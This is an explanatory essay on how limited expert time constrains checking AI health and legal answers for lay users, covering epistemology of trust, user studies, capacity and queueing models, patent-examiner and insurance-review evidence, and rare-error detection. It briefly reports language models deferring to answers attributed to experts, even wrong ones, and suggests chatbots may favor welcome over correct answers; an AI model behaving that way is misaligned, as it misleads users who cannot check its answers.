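# Expert attention as the bottleneck in checking AI answers for lay users

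## Why can't lay users check AI answers for themselves?

AI chatbots now answer questions about medicine, law, tax and science for people with no training in those fields. The answers arrive in seconds, cost little or nothing and usually read well, but some are wrong, and the person who asked often cannot tell. Doctors, lawyers, accountants and scientists could tell, but their working hours are limited and they see only some of the answers. How much they can check in that time is a practical problem for hospitals, AI companies and regulators. It rests on the older philosophical problem of how anyone can reasonably rely on knowledge they cannot test.

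A *lay user* is someone who asks an AI a question in a field where they lack the training to judge the answer. Whether someone is a lay user depends on the question, so a cardiologist asking about inheritance tax is one. An *expert* is someone who knows the field well and can apply that knowledge to new questions. A *check* is one expert examining one AI answer and then approving, correcting or rejecting it. Clicking through to a source is useful, but it doesn't count as a check when a lay user does it.

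### Relying on people who know better

Nobody has the evidence for most of what they believe. The philosopher John Hardwig starts from this point in his much-cited paper *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), where he lists beliefs of his own for which he has no evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburetor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them but not for all of them, and he would need years of training to understand much of it.

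Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a claim. A layperson, B, has none, but has good reasons to think that A has investigated it properly. Those reasons concern A and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. Hardwig holds that they still make it rational for B to believe the claim, even if B could never do the research or follow A's explanation of it. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational the more their society knew, which he thinks absurd. Having good reason to believe something only because someone else has the evidence is called *epistemic dependence*.

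Experts also rely on work they can't check themselves. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47. Many of these authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig argues that a layperson may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good. He concludes that a patient should not diagnose himself, even if he has conflicting medical opinions or has read up a little. He also requires that a chain of people trusting other people end with someone who has the evidence, a condition that matters a good deal for AI.

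Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that laypeople depend on experts but disputes the idea that they believe without evidence. Byerly defends self-reliance more fully in *The Special Value of Epistemic Self-Reliance*, arguing directly against the philosopher Linda Zagzebski rather than Hardwig. Byerly argues that achievements are valuable and that some require people to use their own abilities. For example, a man stuck on a Sudoku turns down his wife's offer of the solution and works it out. If he had accepted, the grid would hold the same numbers, but he would not have solved the puzzle. Byerly thinks self-reliance can be worthwhile even when it is a less reliable way to reach the truth.

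That seems right about Sudoku but is much less persuasive about drug doses, where the person asking wants a correct answer and can be harmed by a wrong one. Dellsén gives a more useful defense of independent thinking in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*. He argues that experts should make up their own minds because their agreement then becomes a reliable guide for everybody else. If thousands of climate scientists had taken the word of a few powerful colleagues, their consensus would carry no more weight than the word of those few. His defense applies only to experts and assumes that laypeople defer to them.

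Can an AI stand in for Hardwig's expert? Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, think an AI's outputs can be justified even if it understands nothing, provided they reliably track the truth. They want trust to rest on demonstrated competence and on outputs that people can test and refute. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, says people should treat an AI's output as one reason among others. They should hold back from relying on it when the question is outside the system's proven area, when there are signs of bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they know something the system probably did not consider. This is sensible advice for a physician. A lay user can perhaps spot a disagreement, but judging the other conditions mostly requires knowledge of the field.

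### Five kinds of evidence and a sore knee

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig was too pessimistic about laypeople. Someone who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert has better reasons than another. (The definition of an expert above is roughly his.) His test case is a novice facing two experts who contradict each other. She has no opinion on the subject that she trusts enough to decide between them, and no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five things she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, and the two experts' credentials, interests and track records.

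A 70-year-old woman who takes lisinopril and a water pill for her blood pressure might ask two chatbots whether she can take ibuprofen every day for a few weeks for knee pain. One says yes, with food, and links to a page about ibuprofen and the stomach. The other says no, not before she has talked to her doctor. The cautious answer is better because ibuprofen combined with those two drugs can injure the kidneys. Good models will often catch this, but she still has to choose between the two answers.

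She can begin with the arguments. Goldman separates *exoteric* statements, which a novice can verify, from *esoteric* ones, which only trained people can judge. She can verify that she takes a water pill, but the answer depends on the esoteric claims that the combination threatens her kidneys and that this danger outweighs a few weeks of relief. Goldman says she can still judge expertise indirectly. If one side keeps producing rebuttals and the other never manages any, that is some sign that the first has superior expertise. But he warns that quick, smooth replies are weak evidence of expertise, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. The warning applies fully to chatbots, because a language model can produce fluent prose whether or not the content is right. Displayed reasoning may make this worse. *Chain-of-thought*, the step-by-step working that some systems show, encourages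 users to credit the system with superior understanding and defer to it, according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026).

Next she might ask a third chatbot and go with the majority. Goldman shows with a little probability theory when this helps. Let H be the claim that ibuprofen is safe for her, and let X and Y stand for two sources each endorsing H. Their joint endorsement should move her by the ratio

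$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The left-hand fraction is the weight of X alone, and the right-hand fraction is the weight Y adds. If each source endorses a safe drug 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, one endorsement multiplies her odds by 4, and two independent endorsements multiply them by 16. But if Y repeats X's endorsement 90% of the time whether H is true or false, the right-hand fraction is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the two endorsements together multiply her odds by only 4. Goldman's own example is a guru with slavish followers, who add no evidence however many there are.

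Chatbots are probably somewhere in between. Their developers train them on overlapping bodies of web text, so they are likely to share some mistakes, and she cannot find out which. She can also bias the test herself. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that language models shift toward an answer when the prompt attributes it to an expert, and that the shift grows with the stated level of expertise. This held for wrong answers too, which the models then gave with more confidence. Models built for extended reasoning were about as susceptible as the rest. If she mentions that a pharmacist friend thinks ibuprofen is fine, a "yes" from the next chatbot may do little more than repeat her friend's opinion.

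Goldman treats credentials as a stored form of agreement, since they show that people who know the field have vouched for the holder. A chatbot has no medical license. The nearest equivalent is its score on a medical test, which developers and outside evaluators publish. The score may be good, and it is real evidence about the system, but it is an average over the test's questions. A lay user doesn't know whether those questions included three interacting drugs in a 70-year-old whose kidney function isn't stated.

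An outsider can find out about interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of research reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This test helps little with the sore knee, since neither chatbot's developer obviously gains from a yes or a no. But developers gain when users come back, which could favor welcome answers over correct ones. If so, both chatbots would be biased in the same way, and Goldman notes that novices have the most trouble seeing a bias that runs through a whole field.

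The remaining source of evidence is a person's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best. Some statements that only experts can assess today can be checked by anyone later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the prediction came true. A novice who sees someone get such things right repeatedly can infer that the person is an expert without learning the subject.

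Medical advice often fails to become exoteric in this way. The woman will know within days whether her knee feels better, but early kidney damage usually causes no symptoms, so detecting it takes a blood test and someone to read it. Her own experience is also a very small sample. If one answer in fifty were harmful and every harm were obvious, about two users in three would still see no failure in their first twenty answers. A proper track record needs many cases and somebody qualified to grade them, so it uses up the same expert hours. Goldman points out, though, that it need not start from nothing each time, because experts who have proved themselves can vouch for others.

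### What a cited page can settle

On her own, the user can only open the link and see whether the page exists, who published it, and whether it really recommends taking ibuprofen with food. That will catch an invented reference or a garbled quotation, but it won't tell her whether the answer weighed the right considerations. The page on ibuprofen and the stomach may be entirely accurate and not mention water pills, and she would notice the omission only if she already knew that her kidneys matter.

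Even trained people have trouble with the simpler task of checking an answer against its sources. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots on research tasks of their own choosing. The researchers encountered answers whose sources were hidden and others that did not match the source they cited. ChatGPT and Perplexity also listed more sources than their answers referred to.

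Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested how well 162 US adults from an online panel could check AI-generated answers. Each person judged 15 answers about three popular science articles on threatened animals, covering details such as where a study took place and what it mainly found. The researchers planted errors so that, on average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group got the full article, a second got the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant, and a third got only an AI-written explanation. The instructions described this explanation as a different AI's verdict on whether the answer was correct, but the researchers had actually prompted the model to justify the answer.

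| Support given | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong. Overall accuracy differed little between the groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. Users should have accepted about 70% of the answers, but those with an AI explanation accepted 86.5%. They accepted nearly all the correct answers, which kept their overall accuracy close to that of the other groups, but missed more than half of the wrong ones. They were just as confident as the other groups. They also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more (5.4 on a seven-point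 scale, against 4.1 among those given the article and 4.3 among those given the passages), although they trusted the explanation itself no more than the others trusted their material.

The gap was wider for lists and summaries than for simple facts such as a location. The participants had no stake in the result, and people checking advice about their own health might try harder. An explanation that gave the case for and against an answer might also do less harm than one written to justify it. But in the most important respect, the task was easier than checking answers in real life, because the article contained everything needed to judge an answer and participants never had to notice that a consideration was missing.

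### How often an expert sees the answer

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026. In the past year, 32% had used AI for health information or advice, including 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and of those who asked about mental health, 42% followed up with a mental health professional. The margins of error for these two groups are 6 and 8 percentage points, respectively. So roughly one in eight American adults had asked an AI about their physical health and not followed up with a provider.

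Some of those people surely didn't need a doctor. But a follow-up visit doesn't necessarily include a check of the AI's answer. The poll did not establish whether the patient mentioned the answer or whether the professional examined it, and the patient may already have acted on it before the visit. The 58% is better read as an upper limit on the share of these users whose own provider checked the answer.

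The reasons people gave for turning to AI suggest that the missed visits won't simply happen later. Most users (65%) named quick information as a major reason, 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. For 19%, a major reason was that they could not afford to see someone, and this share rose to 32% among users with household incomes below $40,000. For 18%, a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. That share was 38% among users under 30 and 6% among those aged 50 and over.

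Of users who had asked about physical health, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses, but only 19% were very satisfied. Satisfaction is a weak guide to accuracy for the same reasons that a personal track record is. Two years earlier, Presiado, Montero and colleagues (2024) polled the public for KFF and found that 56% of adults, and half of those who used AI, were not confident that they could tell true from false information from chatbots. At that time, 17% of adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month. By June 2026, that share had risen to 29% (KFF, 2026).

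The March poll also found that 16% of all adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care. If an answer wrongly reassures one of these people, they may skip the appointment where a doctor might have caught the mistake.

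## How much expert time would it take to check every answer?

Suppose an AI company wanted an expert to look at every answer before a lay user acted on it. Whether it could do so depends on the number of answers, the time each check takes and the hours its experts have. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this condition for patent offices, courts and journals that receive more and more AI-assisted submissions:

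$$V \times L \le C$$

Checking every answer takes V × L of expert time, where V is the number of answers that need a check in some period and L is the time each check takes at the required depth. This *review load* must not exceed C, the expert time available in that period. A physician with six hours a day and two minutes per check can check 180 answers a day. If 360 arrive, the physician must either leave half of them unchecked or spend only one minute on each.

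Most real arrangements check only some of the answers. Let N be the number of answers in a batch and p the share that contain an error. *Coverage*, c, is the share of answers that get a check, and the *detection rate*, d, is the share of errors in checked answers that the checker catches. Of the N × p wrong answers, experts see a fraction c and catch a fraction d of those, so

$$\text{errors reaching users} = N \times p \times (1 - c \times d)$$

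This assumes that experts pick answers at random and correct every error they catch.

If an AI gives a million answers and 2% are wrong, it makes 20,000 errors. Suppose experts check 5% of the answers, which is 50,000 answers containing 1,000 errors, and catch 60% of those errors. They stop 600 errors, and the other 19,400 get through. At two minutes per check, this takes 1,667 hours, most of a working year for one person. Lowering the AI's error rate from 2% to 1.94% would prevent the same number of errors without any checking.

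| Change to the example | Expert hours | Errors reaching users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,667 | 19,400 |
| Coverage doubled to 10% | 3,333 | 18,800 |
| Detection raised to 100% | 1,667 | 19,000 |
| Every answer checked | 33,333 | 8,000 |
| AI error rate halved to 1% | 1,667 | 9,700 |

The 2% is only an illustration. Naito cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%, but rates vary with the model and the question. Low coverage limits what checking can achieve at any error rate, because even perfect checkers who see 5% of the answers miss 95% of the errors.

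Once the experts have no spare time, growth in use lets more errors through. Coverage is then C/(N × L), so the experts catch p × d × C/L errors regardless of N, the number of answers. If the same experts face ten million answers instead of one million, they still catch 600 errors, and 199,400 get through.

### Forty million people a day

OpenAI's figures on health questions to ChatGPT allow a rough estimate of how much checking experts would have to do. According to its report *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026), more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. More than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, which OpenAI puts at billions of messages a week.

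If each of those people asks one question and each check takes two minutes, checking every answer takes 1.33 million hours a day. That would require about 222,000 physicians, each reviewing for six hours a day, seven days a week. But people often send several messages. If "billions" means two billion messages a week, checking them takes about 67 million hours a week, which would require 2.2 million physicians each reviewing for 30 hours. Two billion a week is about seven messages per person on each day they ask. A physician could read all seven in one sitting, which would presumably take longer than one short check but less time than seven, so the real requirement is probably between the two estimates.

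The World Health Organization estimated that there were about 12.7 million doctors worldwide in 2020. The lower figure is less than 2% of them and the higher one about 17%, so both are possible in theory. But these doctors already have patients. Six hours of reviewing takes as long as 18 appointments of 20 minutes, so 222,000 reviewers would give up about four million appointments a day. Some people already turn to chatbots because they can't get an appointment.

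Two minutes is also a guess, and it may be too low. To check the ibuprofen advice for the woman with the sore knee, a physician would want to know how well her kidneys work, which her message may not mention. At ten minutes per message, checking two billion messages would occupy 11 million physicians, nearly all there are. Better-informed answers can take longer to check. Since July 2026, US users have been able to connect their medical records to the chatbot, as OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes. This should improve the answers, but a physician would have to read the record to check whether an answer fits it.

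The number of people asking has also grown. In January, OpenAI said that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asked about health in a given week, or a little over 200 million people. By July its figure was over 300 million, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), a report on the same launch by the Chinese technology site IT之家. If messages grew in proportion, the estimate for this one company's chatbot would rise from 2.2 million physicians to 3.3 million.

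Many of these messages need no physician. OpenAI counts 1.6 to 1.9 million a week about health insurance, such as comparing plans or handling a bill. Leaving them out barely changes the total, since they make up about 0.1% of two billion (though the count appears to cover only the United States). Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a project in which 73,852 people in the US shared a year of ChatGPT conversations, found that about a quarter of the health conversations asked about a symptom or condition and a fifth sought emotional support. If messages worldwide divided up the same way, and only the symptom and condition questions needed a physician, the 2.2 million would fall to about 560,000.

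Checking only symptom questions would save a lot of expert time, but it would not be safe. A question about a drug or a test result can need a doctor just as much, and someone seeking emotional support may be in danger and need a different professional. Symptom questions alone are also very common. A quarter of Americans say they use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, according to Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments why Americans use AI chatbots for health* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults.

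Other professions would also have answers to check. In the Rutgers University data, 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law, and 53% of these were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. That is about 4% of all conversations, compared with the 10% that were mainly about health.

### Why users wait before the hours run out

Having enough expert hours in total doesn't guarantee a quick check, because questions arrive in clumps. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, cases arrive at random, at an average of λ an hour, and one expert takes them in order. The time each case takes varies randomly around an average of two minutes, so the expert can handle μ = 30 cases an hour.

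Let P(n) be the share of the time that n cases are waiting or in hand. Over a long period the line must grow from n to n + 1 as often as it shrinks back again, so λP(n) = μP(n + 1). Every extra case in the line is therefore λ/μ times as likely as the last, and the average number of cases comes to λ/(μ − λ). A general result called Little's law equates this average with the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a case spends in the system. Dividing by λ gives

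$$\text{mean wait, including the check itself} = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the expert is busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes |

The capacity condition holds in every row. Going from 24 to 29 arrivals adds about a fifth to the work but makes users wait six times as long. At 30 or more, the line never stabilizes. To keep the wait at ten minutes with this one expert, an organization has to pay for 12 idle minutes an hour.

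Sharing a queue shortens waits a great deal. If ten such experts share one queue and 290 cases arrive in an hour, each expert is as busy as in the bottom row, but the mean wait is about 7 minutes under the same assumptions. So a large platform could keep its general physicians almost fully occupied without long waits, while a small clinic or a rare specialty could not.

Even a large platform needs experts available outside working hours. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in the US happen before 8 a.m. or after 5 p.m. If physicians check answers only between those hours, someone who asks at 6 p.m. waits 14 hours for a reply that the AI wrote in seconds. Most of the people KFF polled were drawn to AI mainly by quick information, so many of them would probably not wait.

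### What happens when use keeps growing

Naito asks how long an institution that can still check everything will be able to go on doing so. Let the review load start at W₀ and grow by a fraction g each year. Capacity starts at C₀ and grows by a fixed amount each year, the fraction a of C₀, as it would with steady hiring. The initial slack is s = C₀/W₀, which is greater than 1. The load catches up with capacity at the time t* when

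$$(1+g)^{t^*} = s\,(1 + a t^*)$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$t^* = \frac{\ln s + \ln(1 + a t^*)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Load always overtakes capacity eventually because the logarithm of load rises in a straight line over time, while the logarithm of capacity starts higher but flattens out, so the two cross exactly once. Slack and hiring enter the formula only through logarithms, so increasing them delays the crossing by less than one might hope.

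With no hiring, multiplying capacity by κ delays the point at which the load exceeds capacity by ln κ/ln(1 + g) years, where g is the load's annual growth rate. At 30% growth, doubling capacity delays it by ln 2/ln 1.3, or 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth shrinks the denominator, so an institution that starts with twice the capacity it needs and never hires lasts 5.0 years at 15% growth, compared with 2.6 years at 30%.

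Naito concludes that institutions facing this kind of growth should limit what they take in, citing the preprint server arXiv, which in 2026 began limiting each submitter to two submissions a month. This policy is reasonable for scientific papers but seems unlikely to work for health questions, where the equivalent would be to limit how often people may ask or to check only some of the answers.

The result depends on four assumptions: errors can cause serious harm, no mechanical test can settle whether an output is correct, a person or organization must answer for errors that come to light, and anyone can submit. Naito excludes a hospital whose own staff use AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls its caseload. Lay users with a chatbot are the kind of open population the argument requires, but it is much less clear that anyone is accountable for the answers they get. Naito also describes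 V × L ≤ C as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and no one has measured whether the time per check is growing.

Thirty percent a year is a realistic growth rate, at least for now. KFF found that monthly use rose from 17% to 29% of US adults in two years, or about 31% a year. The share of adults can't keep growing at that rate, since it would pass 100% in less than five years. Use per person can keep rising for longer, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the chatbot more often and for more kinds of task over time. But any proof that load must eventually overtake capacity assumes that growth continues until then.

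Experts never had spare capacity for checking health answers from public chatbots, so here the same algebra describes how coverage shrinks. If experts check 5% of answers today, and the load grows by 30% a year while their number stays fixed, they will be checking 2.5% in 2.6 years. Doubling the number of experts at that point would bring coverage back to 5%, but it would fall to 2.5% again after another 2.6 years.

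### Can't they just hire more experts?

Even if hiring raises capacity only linearly, enough of it can usefully delay the point when the load exceeds capacity. Suppose an institution starts with twice the capacity it needs and its load grows 30% a year. Its capacity lasts 2.6 years without hiring, 3.9 years if it adds a tenth of its original staff every year, and 9.2 years if it adds half. Capacity can also compound, although Naito argues that hiring raises it linearly at best. By Naito's own corollary, the load then overtakes capacity only if the load grows faster.

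*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) finds that reviews at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, have kept pace with submissions at about four per paper since 2021. People who write papers for a conference can usually review other people's, so more submissions bring more potential reviewers. Reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident, which may mean that each check is less useful. But when more lay users ask about their blood pressure, the number of cardiologists who could check the answers doesn't grow with them.

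Training a physician takes roughly a decade, and cheap AI may reduce the number of people who become experts. So for the next several years, physicians would have to take most of the hours for checking from their other medical work. They could do this for a service with thousands of users, but probably not for one with hundreds of millions.

### The price of two minutes

Before chatbots, writing a plausible page of medical advice took time and usually some training. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) makes the same point about scientific papers. The labor of producing one used to work as a rough filter, and AI has removed much of that labor without a similar reduction in the work of checking whether the paper is right.

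Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the same contrast into a model with two costs. The cost of automating a task i is

$$c_A(i) = \frac{H_i}{K_C \,(A + K_{IP})}$$

where H is the complexity of the task, K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is private data. More computing power or more data makes the task cheaper to automate. The cost of verifying the result is

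$$c_H(i) = w(S)\,\frac{t(i)}{S}$$

where S is the expert's accumulated experience, w is what that expert's time costs, and t is how long the truth takes to come out, from milliseconds for a programming error to years for an investment. Computing power doesn't appear in the second formula. Experience makes checking faster but also more expensive per hour, and an expert with twice the experience who charges three times as much costs 50% more per check. Catalini and colleagues call this pattern "verification cost disease."

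In their model, a task is safe to hand over if an AI can do it more cheaply than a human and someone can verify it for less than a budget B, the most anyone would pay for that verification. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that pass the first test minus the share that pass the second. They expect the gap to widen, and expect firms to deploy AI in it anyway because it is profitable.

The model is theoretical and has not been estimated from data. It also multiplies the expert's wage by t, even though a physician may need only two minutes to judge advice whose effects take months to appear. The paper justifies this by counting the time during which the checker is liable for a mistake. Liability is a real cost, but it uses no expert time.

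If a physician's time costs $120 an hour, a two-minute check costs $4, and checking two billion messages a week would cost $8 billion. A lay user might well pay $4 to have an answer about drug interactions checked, but probably not for every message, since the answers themselves are cheap or free. Catalini and colleagues suggest that AI caught on first where people could verify its output in seconds, and they include chat as an example. Health questions don't fit this explanation very well, because hundreds of millions of people ask them every week without being able to verify the answers at all.

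Some verification needs no expert time. Software can test whether a cited page exists, redo the arithmetic in a tax calculation, or look up a list of drugs in a database of interactions. Gan gives a formula for the share of outputs that either software or a person can examine. Written with V, L and C as before, and with m for the share of the checking that software can do at any volume, it is

$$\text{checked share} = \min\left\{1,\; m + (1-m)\,\frac{C}{V \times L}\right\}$$

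If software can check 20% of answers (m = 0.2) and experts have half the hours they need for the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If the volume of answers doubles, the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4. As volume keeps growing, it approaches 0.2. If software can check every answer, the share stays at 1. The formula describes only capacity. Gan notes that it doesn't give the error rate of unchecked answers or show how experts divide their attention.

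Raising m is attractive because it is the only part of the checked share that growth cannot reduce. How far m can rise depends on the question. A database would have caught the ibuprofen problem if the woman had listed her other two drugs, but if she hadn't, somebody would still have had to notice that they were missing.

### Won't better AI need less checking?

This is the more serious objection, and it is clearly right in one respect. Better models matter a great deal for reducing the number of wrong answers that reach lay users. In the running example, checking every answer from an AI that is wrong 2% of the time takes 33,333 hours and still lets 8,000 errors through. An AI that is wrong 0.2% of the time lets 2,000 through without any checking.

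But the error rate doesn't appear in V × L. An expert who has to approve an answer must read it whether it is right or wrong, so checking every answer takes about as many hours when fewer of them are wrong. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, reaches a similar conclusion about people who direct AI on long tasks. In his model, the human effort of specifying, verifying and correcting the work is proportional to the size of the task. In his simulations, a more capable AI cuts the effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the task still doubles the effort. Liang acknowledges that this result is largely built into his assumptions. Automatic verification would reduce the effort but leave it proportional to the size of the task, because people would still have to specify what they want.

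It makes sense to stop checking a reliable system, but someone has to establish that it is reliable, and for which questions. Ma also doubts that better models are enough for science, partly because paper mills and careless authors can keep using worse ones. That worry applies less to a patient who wants a correct answer, although people may well keep using an older or free model that makes more mistakes.

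Naito adds that accuracy can increase volume. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. An agency that has to deal with the consequences should care about that total. But the total can mislead for lay users, because each person who asks is half as likely to get a wrong answer, and many of the new users would otherwise have relied on a web search or a relative. Whether these new users are better off depends on how good those alternatives were.

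Experts also catch fewer errors per hour as the AI becomes more accurate. If each check takes two minutes and experts detect 60% of errors, they spend 2.8 hours for each error they catch when 2% of answers are wrong. When 0.2% are wrong, they spend 28 hours, or about $3,300 at $120 an hour. That would be well worth paying to prevent a fatal overdose, but most errors in health answers are presumably much less serious, and an expert who checks every answer spends as long on the harmless ones as on the dangerous ones.

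## How good is an expert's check under time pressure?

If 2% of a million AI answers are wrong, and experts check every answer but catch only 60% of the errors, 8,000 errors still reach users. The 60% is an assumption. The detection rate probably falls when checkers have less time, and it may also fall as the AI improves and errors become rare. Few studies measure either effect for AI answers. The best evidence on the effect of time pressure comes from the US Patent Office, which has rationed its reviewers' hours since the 1970s.

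### Patent examiners with half the time

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. The average application gets 19 hours to cover reading it, searching earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), writing up any objections and dealing with the applicant's replies. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't state a good reason to reject it must grant it, even if the examiner ran out of time to find one. Granting also requires almost no explanation.

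Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used an odd feature of the patent office's pay scale. Each promotion cuts an examiner's hours per application by 10 to 15%, presumably because senior examiners should work faster. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 23.4 after reaching GS-14.

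The study compared each examiner's work across grades, because promoted examiners might differ from the rest in many ways. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within a technical field, so promotion shouldn't bring easier cases. The data cover almost 1.2 million applications and about 9,000 examiners.

| Measure | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | up 10 to 19 points |
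| Share of rejections based on obviousness | 45% | down 5 points |
| Share of prior art in granted patents that the examiner supplied | 55% | down 2 to 5 points |
| US patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan | 44% | down 7 points |

Where the table gives a range, the smaller number comes from the version that controls for years of experience. The last row is the study's test of quality. The European and Japanese offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application, so their decisions serve as a rough second opinion. If examiners grant more patents and the average patent does worse at those offices, the extra patents must be below average. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner the hours a GS-7 examiner gets would lower the grant rate by about 14 points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year.

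Obviousness rejections fell the most as examiners were promoted, while the other kinds leveled off. To show that an invention isn't new, an examiner needs one earlier document that contains all of it. Showing that it is obvious takes longer, because the examiner has to start from a document that covers part of it and piece together the rest from others. A physician checking the advice about ibuprofen for a sore knee faces a similar task, because the danger lies in a combination that the answer never mentions. If checkers drop this slower scrutiny first, they will be left with the kind that catches misquoted sources and wrong numbers but not dangerous combinations.

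The grant rate jumps each time an examiner is promoted, then drifts down the longer they stay at that grade. By the ninth year at GS-14 it is more than 5 points lower than at the start. If promoted examiners granted more because they were growing lazier, the rate should rise within a grade. The same is true if higher pay were the cause, since pay keeps rising within a grade. Looser formal supervision can't explain the whole pattern either, because examiners stop needing a senior colleague's sign-off only with the last two promotions, while grant rates also rise at the earlier ones. Supervisors may relax informally before then, and the study can't rule that out.

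In 2010 the Patent Office gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, found that the quality of "secondary" drug patents, which cover features such as the way a patient takes the drug, then improved. Nobody had been promoted, so laziness can't explain the improvement. Promotions also had the expected effect: the share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points after one. Patents on active ingredients, which are easier to search for, showed no such effect. The effect was also weaker when the examiner might have had access to the European office's own search report.

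This is good evidence that reviewers with less time approve more things they shouldn't, at least when the check is hard and nobody has gathered the evidence for them. A hospital can't use it to estimate how much worse a two-minute check is than a ten-minute one, because even the reviewers whose time fell from 45 hours to 23 could still read the whole application.

### Three hundred thousand denials

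At the other extreme, the reviewer doesn't read anything. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX that let its doctors deny claims without opening the patient's file. They denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to a summary of the report in Becker's Payer Issues, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds.

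Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims submitted with the correct diagnosis codes. A former official who helped devise the program told ProPublica that the legal department had approved it, and insurance executives said similar systems exist across the industry.

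At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours. Either way, a physician has signed off on every denial, so coverage in the formula for errors reaching users would be 100%. But the detection rate of someone who never opens the file is zero, and an organization that reports only how many answers its experts have approved leaves that rate out. Timing data can show that experts had too little time to check an answer, though not that a longer check was any good.

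The Cigna doctors who denied claims and the examiners who granted patents both gave the answer that took the least work. For AI-written advice, that answer is nearly always approval, because a reviewer has to type out a correction.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

A reviewer who has enough time and is honestly trying can still miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists have studied this *low-prevalence effect* mostly with pictures. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people a mock baggage-screening task. When targets went from being in half of the images to being in 1% of them, people missed four times as large a share of the targets, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of possible remedies. The images were no harder, and the viewers could look for as long as they liked.

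In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists in a working breast cancer screening service miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists under made-up names. This raised the share of cancers in their daily work only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing that it was an experiment.

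The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in the later session, where half of the cases were cancer. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in that session, so it was possible to see those seven. The six readers took about three hours over 100 cases, or less than two minutes per case, which was evidently enough to find most cancers when they expected to find them.

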